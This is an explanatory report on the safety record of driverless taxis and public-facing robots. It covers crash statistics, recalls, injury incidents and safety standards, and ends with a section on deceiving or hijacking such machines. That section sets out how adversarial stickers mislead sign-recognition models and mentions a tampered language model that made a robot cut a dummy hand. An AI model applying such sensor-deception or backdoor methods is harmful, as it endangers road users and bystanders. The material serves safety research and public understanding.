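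At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had only two, that could be luck, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful result, and it doesn't report deaths separately. At least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove away.

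There are indirect reasons to expect driverless cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Alcohol can't impair Waymo's software, and the company designs its cars to keep to speed limits. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo was testing its own software, on crashes that human drivers had caused. A driverless car might kill people in ways that human drivers seldom do, and records of past crashes can't show how often.

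### Tesla, Zoox, Avride and China

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted 14 crashes by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) described eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. Without the Cybercabs' mileage, we can't tell from this count whether they crash more or less often than human drivers, who have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. Eight crashes would be twice the human rate if the Cybercabs had driven one million miles, but 60% below it if they had driven five million.

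Until May 2026, outsiders couldn't judge how serious Tesla's crashes were either, because the company had asked the regulator to black out its crash descriptions, which IIHS's method depends on, as confidential business information. The descriptions are now public, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of the crashes, including one in which the car went up a kerb and into a metal fence. A safety monitor was behind the wheel both times. Crashes with a remote operator driving don't show how well the software drives, and neither do miles on which a monitor prevents a crash.

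The anonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are growing faster than its miles. A few minor collisions can produce such a trend in a small fleet, and the trend doesn't show whether the crash rate is above or below that of human drivers. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but these happened under driver assistance and aren't evidence about robotaxis. Some records of Tesla's driver assistance also remain redacted.

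Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them serious enough that a person might have reported them. None of the ten happened in a car recorded as driverless, and Zoox published no mileage.

Avride supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. Its cars crashed 16 times there and in Austin between the beginning of December 2025 and May 2026, each time with a human monitoring the system, according to the Dallas Observer. Federal investigators who watched videos of the crashes saw cars merge into occupied lanes, fail to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. They wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". This is evidence of specific faults, but calculating a crash rate would also require the cars' mileage.

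Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. American reporting rules don't cover those trips, so none of the studies above includes them. A fair comparison would need the companies' mileage and a benchmark from Chinese roads, where traffic and how often people report crashes may differ.

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are, because each company has its own software, sensors, service area and rules for when a human steps in. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and under the same reporting order. In the IIHS sample, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported, 38 of them in 2023, when Waymo had 16. Cruise published too little mileage data to determine which fleet was safer. It stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one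 of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

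## How do driverless cars fail, and why do repairs not always hold?

Waymo's low average crash rate can hide a fault that appears only near a stopped school bus or a flooded road. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed motorway lanes. The company reported no injuries from the school-bus and motorway incidents. Each time, it changed its software or its operating rules, but some of its cars made the same kind of mistake again.

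### Five kinds of failure

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software doesn't register something that matters | Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs near Phoenix in April 2026 |
| Interpretation | The software registers an event but mistakes it for something else | A Cruise car took a collision with a pedestrian for a side impact in October 2023 |
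| Prediction | The software is wrong about what others will do | Waymo cars moved off to make way for school buses that were staying put in autumn 2025 |
| Planning | The software registers a hazard but chooses a bad response | A Waymo car detected deep water in San Antonio in April 2026, slowed and drove on |
| Conditions outside the design domain | The car meets conditions its operator meant it to avoid | Two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta in May 2026, a month after new flood restrictions |

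An incident can involve more than one type of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for Waymo's cars entering motorway roadworks: the software failed to recognise the roadworks, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Engineers need to know which cause applied, because better recognition of roadworks won't help if a car detects the closure but drives in to avoid something else.

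### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software then mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb to get out of traffic. That would have been sensible after a minor side impact, but the woman was underneath the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Most human drivers who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have stayed where they were and got out to look.

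California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

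Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for this. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and put it into wide use in mid-September. With this version, Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road while children could still be crossing.

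That September, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street, passing in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turning left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers had noticed their cars passing more buses, and they identified the fault that month. The company installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its chief safety officer said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

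By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News, and by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation there.

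On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall, a formal declaration of a safety defect, covering 3,067 cars. Waymo had already updated the cars, so they did not have to go to a garage. Its report linked only 12 citations to the fault. Austin alone had issued 20, and Atlanta's schools knew of six more cases of cars passing buses, so other faults were probably also causing this.

The violations continued in January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin and then passed it after a remote assistant wrongly said the bus's signals were off. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

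On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The repair didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the completed repair and the inquiry. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed 20 buses in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally.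 In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which would make it possible to calculate that share.

Waymo's count of citations is also an imperfect measure. Schools close for the summer, and a car that passes a bus gets a citation only if someone sees or records it. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation. But the Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record cars passing its stop arms. If other buses there have them too, several school months without a citation is fairly good evidence that the cars have improved.

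### Why a repair can pass its tests

Waymo said the November correction passed validation before it went into the cars. Engineers can test such a repair by replaying recordings of the original failures, along with simulated variations, and checking that the new software behaves properly. These tests mainly cover the causes the engineers know about. The correction kept cars from moving off to make way for a bus, but it did not address the January failure, in which a car stopped correctly and then moved because a person gave it a wrong answer.

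Replayed recordings also become less realistic once the software changes. If the original car drove on and the repaired one stays still, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted. The simulator has to predict this, and its prediction may be wrong in the same way as that of the car's own software.

Some faults are too rare for a test to catch reliably. Suppose that repaired software still illegally passes one stopped bus in 2,000. A test with 1,000 buses would find no failures about 61% of the time. If 3,000 cars each meet one stopped bus a week, the fleet would illegally pass three buses every two weeks on average.

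A repair can also cause a new fault elsewhere. The feature that makes cars give way to priority vehicles caused no known trouble until engineers changed the prediction method, and the combination made cars drive past school buses. Testing each part separately could have missed this. The November release included other changes to how cars behave around buses, each of which could have had side effects.

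### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and continued, so better sensors would not have prevented this. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. The recall covered versions of its system going back to March 2022, so the flaw may have gone unnoticed for four years.

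On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather limits to keep them out of places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while its engineers worked on a lasting repair. About a month later, after a rainstorm in Atlanta, videos showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater. Waymo had thought it could fix the problem without interrupting service, but it then paused service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, according to SFist (2026). The Dallas Observer soon reported that the pause covered six cities.

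Either Waymo's April restriction covered the flooded streets in Atlanta and the cars were there despite it, or Waymo had drawn the restriction too narrowly. A rule based on maps and forecasts will sometimes fail in either way because water can collect where nobody expected it, so the car still needs to stop when it detects the water.

### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo's cars entered roadworks near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, after passing signs that warned of closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones closing off a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). A passenger that month said he could see construction signs, lights and police ahead, and that the car sped up. Waymo stopped offering motorway rides, recalled 3,871 cars in June and updated their software. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's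 *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. From 11 November, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every motorway in the state. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had recurred even though corrective action had followed those in May (quoted in CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless motorway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

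The two causes in the June recall report suggest one way the repair could have failed. An update that helped the software recognise more roadworks might leave it just as likely to enter them to avoid another hazard. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed motorway lanes and said it was still working on the remedy. It filed another for junctions where officers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

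### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which doesn't yet give a probable cause.

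Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). This is plausible, because if both braked equally hard, the software would have needed to react only about a third of a second sooner than the human. But the comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down before reaching a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

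A car that brakes steadily with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$, from an initial speed $v$, reaches the speed

$$v_1=\sqrt{v^2-2ad}$$

Braking over a given distance therefore reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of $17^2-6^2=253$. Stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only $15^2=225$, so if the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it should have stopped before reaching her. The limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier.

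By Waymo's figures, an attentive human driver approaching at 10 mph would also have stopped in time, mainly because the car would travel about three metres less in each second before braking than it would at 17 mph. At the legal 25 mph, the same driver would have hit the girl before starting to brake. The software probably did better than most people would have at its speed or above, and worse than a driver who had slowed right down. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators say they will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school.

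### One flaw in every car

Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one misses a closure sign, the next is likely to miss it too. Engineers call this correlated failure. With human drivers, one driver's mistake is little guide to whether the next will make it. Of the 16 motorway incursions counted above in Phoenix and the Bay Area, 15 happened on three days.

A fleet's average breakdown rate doesn't show the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis breaks down on average once in 1,000 days. If they fail independently, about one breaks down each day, and more than ten almost never do so on the same day. If they fail only from a shared cause, all 1,000 stop at once about every 1,000 days, which can block a city's streets even though the average rate is the same.

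In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* explains that Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals. But some cars had sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars blocked streets, and Waymo suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Unconfirmed figures in HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* suggest that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

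In this case the cars shared a support team as well as software. If 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each takes 30 seconds to answer, eight or nine people can handle them all. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, the company needs more than 80 people. Waymo's cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco again during the Fourth of July fireworks. Even one stationary car can be dangerous. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance near the site of a mass shooting in Austin.

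A company can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it in a few cars first, as Waymo did with its November 2025 correction. This works well for common faults, but a fault that occurs at one stopped bus in 2,000 may not show up until most of the fleet has the update. A slow release also leaves the old fault in the remaining cars for longer.

Shared software lets a company repair its whole fleet quickly. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus correction in about 3,000 cars, and it applied the flood restriction to every car on the day of the incident. Nobody can correct human drivers all at once, including the five who passed the bus in Austin. Owners of ordinary recalled cars often have to take them to a dealer, and some never do.

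Sending a repair quickly helps only if the repair works. By November 2026, Waymo had sent its whole fleet two repairs, one for school buses and one for roadworks, and neither had ended the problem. Keeping cars off motorways is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't depend on engineers having found every cause. It makes some journeys longer and more expensive, but that is reasonable while road workers are at risk.

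## What can go wrong when robots move and act among people?

A 50 kg delivery robot moving at 5 mph has about 125 joules of kinetic energy, less than 1/400 of the energy of a two-tonne taxi at 17 mph, so it is much less likely than a car to kill someone it hits. But robots work in places where people don't expect a vehicle, such as pavements, shops and kitchens. Some also have arms that can trap a hand or legs that can give way.

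### What a factory fence does

A large robot arm in a car plant usually works inside a fence. Opening the gate stops the arm, and brakes lock its joints. Engineers know where each part will arrive and how heavy it is, and they can test the arm's whole routine before production starts. The people nearby are trained adults who know where the stop button is.

A home has none of these advantages. People move the furniture, a toddler may crawl up behind the robot, and a visitor may never have seen it before. The manufacturer can't inspect every home, so its engineers have to design for rooms they will never see.

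Robots can injure people through impact, crushing, dropped loads and falls. Crushing can be worse than an impact of the same force, because someone pinned against a wall can't move away and the force continues. A dropped load, such as a pan of boiling water, can do more harm than the robot itself.

A stop button doesn't remove all these hazards. If brakes lock a gripper around someone's fingers, the fingers stay trapped, and a gripper that opens when it loses power drops whatever it is holding. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. Engineers can program it to kneel before switching off, but kneeling takes time and won't work if the battery or a leg motor has failed.

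### The energy of a fall

The G1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells to the public, weighs about 35 kg and stands about 1.3 metres tall. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, a fall releases up to

$$E=mgh=35\times9.8\times0.7\approx240\text{ joules}$$

A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, gives contact limits for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It allows a force $F$ of 280 newtons on the chest in a brief impact and treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 25,000 newtons per metre. The energy that the chest can absorb within the limit is

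$$\frac{F^2}{2k}=\frac{280^2}{2\times25{,}000}\approx1.6\text{ joules}$$

The fall releases about 150 times as much energy. Most of it would usually go into the floor and the robot's own body, so this doesn't mean the robot would hit someone 150 times too hard. A robot that has tipped 45 degrees when it hits a bystander has released only about 70 joules. Padding would spread the force, and a person might step aside or push the robot away.

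Other omissions make the comparison too lenient. The limits come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they don't show what is safe for a child or a frail person. The calculation also leaves out sharp edges, blows to the head and the danger of being pinned under the robot. Even so, the contact would exceed the limit if just 1% of the energy went into someone's chest.

A robot's motors can add to the force of a blow. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges he warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull", as Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired*. He claims the company's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull in the company's own impact tests, according to Robotics and Automation News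 (2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, though press reports disagree on whether it was a quarter or three-quarters of an inch deep.

Gruendel says Figure dismissed him days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025). Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance (Notebookcheck, *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*).

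Even if the alleged test results are accurate, they only show how hard the robot can hit, not how often it would hit anyone. Software can limit its speed and force in normal use, but that offers little protection if the same software malfunctions. Outsiders could judge the risk better if Figure published the tests and the limits it sets for use near people.

### Delivery robots in traffic and on pavements

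In October 2026, a delivery robot built by Starship Technologies and used by the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were hurt when standing passengers fell, according to the city's transport company in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

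Starship's chief operating officer said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. From the robot's position, the pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that he also blamed a faulty light sensor and said the robot may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching. That last explanation is hard to reconcile with the presence of the bus, unless the robot failed to detect it or misjudged its path.

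The transport company said the robot had left before the police came. Starship replied that its support staff had moved the robot to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. Estonian rules require operators to alert the emergency services if they can recognise that someone is hurt, for example through a camera. But the robot's cameras faced the street, and the injured people were inside the bus.

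A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, says he suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone in October 2025 when a delivery robot suddenly cut in front of him. Avride, which also supplies robotaxis to Uber, made the robot. Bystanders had to block it with their legs because it started to drive on with its delivery, according to 이 (2026) in the Korean-language *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절*. The cyclist plans to sue. Avride confirmed that an accident had happened and said it programs its robots to follow traffic rules, but declined to discuss the details. Its website had claimed that the robots never collide with people or obstacles.

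In another lawsuit, Trudy Perez alleges that a Starship robot reversed into her leg without warning in September 2023 and knocked her down. Perez, then a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, also accuses an unnamed remote operator of failing to intervene or of steering the robot into her, according to court records cited in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*. Starship disputes liability. Its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her injuries and that some of her health problems predated the incident, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*.

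Arizona law requires someone to monitor each delivery robot actively and be able to take control. After the Tallinn collision, Starship said it could not monitor its robots constantly because it has several thousand worldwide. It is difficult to see how the company could satisfy such a rule with the staffing it describes, though its statement doesn't show what its staff were doing in Arizona three years earlier.

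Two robots from different companies smashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week in March 2026. Nobody was hurt. Cameras and lidar have difficulty detecting clear glass, though neither company had announced a cause. People can also trip over stationary or slow robots. One man told the Chicago Tribune (2026) that he needed stitches and a tetanus injection after tripping over a Serve Robotics robot while trying to catch a bus. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

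### Humanoids in front of crowds

A G1 humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and it kicked him in the stomach. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) cites reports that the boy was not seriously hurt, and that another G1 injured a child at a festival in March when it swung its arm during a dance.

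Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons. That is below the 220 newtons ISO/TS 15066 allows for brief contact with an adult's abdomen, but the boy still doubled over in pain. Either the kick was harder than Lim's figure or the adult limit is too high for a small child.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". They may well be right, because performers usually program such routines in advance, and a robot can complete a programmed kick without checking whether anyone is in range. A rope a few metres from the robot would have prevented the injury at almost no cost.

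A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. In March 2026, a woman in Macau needed hospital treatment after she looked up from her phone and noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Police said the robot had not touched her, and its operator said he was testing it for a promotion, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*.

These incidents show that organisers are letting the public stand within reach of machines that a factory would keep behind a fence. They provide little evidence of how well humanoids make decisions, because people had programmed the movements or were controlling the robot.

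### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its taxis injure people, but robot companies publish much less. The table draws on The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* and ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*.

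| Source of the figure | What it gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coco Robotics | More than one million miles, with one collision with "a structure like this" | Injuries and other kinds of collision |
| Serve Robotics | Hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a "serious incident" | Mileage and a definition of "serious" |
| Starship | Several thousand robots worldwide | Mileage and injuries |
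| Estonia's road accident register | No injuries or deaths from accidents with delivery robots | Mileage and unreported accidents |

The Estonian official described the register after the Tallinn collision, but that accident had not yet been entered, even though it made international news. She acknowledged that people may not report some incidents to the police. Reports can also be hard to find. The police file on Perez's fall, *Case DR2023-02385* (2023), uses the incident code "Injured/Ill Person", so a search by category would not show that a robot was involved.

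Complaints are a poor measure of how safe delivery robots are. In Chicago, the organiser of a petition against the robots says it has gathered hundreds of incident reports. In Santa Monica, California, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge calls complaints "pretty infrequent" (Tu, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). Neither source shows which city's robots are safer, because a petition attracts people who are already annoyed and many people with minor injuries won't contact the city.

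A useful injury rate would count the people robots pass as well as the miles they travel, since a robot may meet hundreds of people per mile on a shopping street and almost none in a suburb at night. Accidents with home robots are even harder to track, because they usually have no outside witness, and a hospital may record only that the patient fell.

### From a spoken request to a movement

Developers increasingly use language models so that people can give robots instructions in ordinary words. In one arrangement, the model writes a plan and separate software carries it out. If someone asks for a mug, the model might choose "go to the kitchen", "find the mug", "pick it up" and "bring it back" from a list of the robot's existing skills.

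Google's SayCan system (2022) chose each step by multiplying two estimates:

$$\text{score}=p(\text{step is useful}\mid\text{request})\times p(\text{step succeeds}\mid\text{situation})$$

If the language model rates "pick up the mug" as 0.8 useful and the robot has a 0.5 chance of succeeding from where it stands, the two numbers are multiplied together for a score of 0.4. "Go to the kitchen" might score higher until the robot gets there. Neither the usefulness rating nor the chance of success directly measures whether a step could hurt someone, so developers have to add a separate check or rely on the language model to give harmful steps a low rating.

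In newer systems, one model handles more of the process. Developers can take a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it produces movements directly. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), for example, encodes small changes in the position and rotation of a robot's arm as tokens, the units in which language models produce text. This approach lets a robot respond to objects its engineers never listed, but there may be no written plan for a safety filter to check.

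In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested language models that might direct robots. They described tasks involving people of different races, genders, religions, nationalities and disabilities, and compared the models' answers. They also asked the models whether harmful or illegal tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot.

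Every AI model tested for use in robots was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. Some models gave certain groups a lower priority for rescue, and some approved taking away a person's mobility aid. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the models tested. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results don't show how often current ones would approve the same commands.

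SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test by Yin and colleagues, comes closer to testing a working robot because the models must plan and carry out actions in a simulated home. It has 750 tasks, many of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and replacing its language model made little difference. These tests also predate the current models.

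A text test can show that a model would fail to block a harmful command, but the robot might be unable to carry it out, or another safeguard might stop it. Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety. A model that refuses to "steal a man's walking stick" might agree to "tidy away the stick by the chair", because the second command doesn't mention that the man needs the stick to stand up. Even when a model chooses a harmless task, the robot may knock someone over while doing it. Testing for that requires a physical robot, instruments to measure its speed and force, and dummies in place of people.

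### Standards for a robot that can fall over

The main standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, does not apply where the public has access. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, excludes service robots and consumer products from the scope of the standard's first part. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that help people in daily life, including in homes. According to BSI, the British standards body, it doesn't address robots in industry. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance. A humanoid robot in a warehouse therefore has no safety standard of its own.

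ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It sets safety requirements for industrial robots that actively keep themselves stable, whether on legs, wheels or anything else. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, according to ISO, meaning experts were reviewing the text before a wider vote by national standards bodies. A project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026. The draft doesn't cover some hazards, such as those from extreme climates or carrying molten metal or acid, according to DIN, the German standards body.

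The finished standard would still not cover a humanoid in a home or on a street, because it applies only to industrial environments. A related draft from ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. By that definition, the standard would cover a humanoid stacking shelves in a closed warehouse but not the same robot stacking shelves among customers in a shop.

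## Can an outsider deceive these machines or take them over?

Security researchers have taken control of cars, humanoid robots and vacuum cleaners that were on sale to the public, usually over a wireless connection or through the manufacturer's servers. Misleading a machine's cameras works well in laboratories but inconsistently on commercial cars. Criminals have mainly stolen cars and data, and there is no publicly known case of an attacker crashing a driverless taxi by hacking it.

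An outsider can deceive a machine by changing what its sensors detect, without altering its software. An outsider can also take control of the machine over a network by sending commands that it accepts as genuine. Stealing data may not affect the machine at all, so its owner may never notice the theft.

| | In laboratories and staged tests | On products, by researchers | By criminals, vandals and protesters |
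|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving sensors | Stickers made a research model misread a stop sign | Stickers hid a stop sign from one of four car models | Copied number plates, traffic cones on robotaxis |
| Taking control | A tampered language model made a robot cut a dummy hand | Jeep cars, Unitree robots, Shark vacuums | Keyless car theft, hijacked vacuums |
| Stealing data | Researchers rebuilt faces from templates | Number-plate cameras open to anyone online | Photographs of travellers, live feeds from about 150,000 cameras |

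### Why stickers can mislead a camera

A recognition model turns thousands of pixel values into a score, for example for "stop sign". If each pixel $i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the score changes by roughly

$$\Delta s=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is how sensitive the score is to that pixel. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels, each with a sensitivity of 0.001, and each changes by 0.01. If every change pushes the score down, it falls by 1. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.003. Dirt and shadows are closer to the random case, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up.

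Attackers can't adjust single pixels on a real sign, so they make larger changes in a few places, such as adding stickers, and look for a pattern that fools the system from many distances and angles. A person can still recognize a stop sign altered this way.

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A model misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes how harmless signs and logos were altered so that a model classified them as traffic signs. Both experiments used research models, and the researchers did not test whether a car would have driven through a junction without stopping. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was, by its own account, the first demonstration against a commercial system.

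### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, reports a much broader test. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States and drove them at 5 mph past signs altered with stickers on a rooftop car park. They made the stickers with three published methods and two freely available recognition models, because an attacker would not normally have the car's own software.

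The testers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two involved the same car, which missed a stop sign every time. The stickers therefore had a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their stickers on unfamiliar models.

One likely reason is that a pattern designed to fool one model exploits sensitivities that another model may not share. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute later if they hadn't yet driven past it.

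To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, the stickers have to work every time the car might recognise it. If there are $n$ such moments and the stickers work at each with probability $q$, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is $q^n$. With $q$ at 90% and $n$ at 20, that chance is 12%. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so one with a 10% chance of working at each of the 20 moments would succeed 88% of the time. These calculations treat the moments as independent, but successive images look alike, so the real gap between hiding a sign and faking one is probably smaller.

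Memory can't explain all of the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The low success rate applies only to hiding signs, since Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars. They also tried each combination only three times, and stickers that work half the time would fail all three attempts in one case out of eight.

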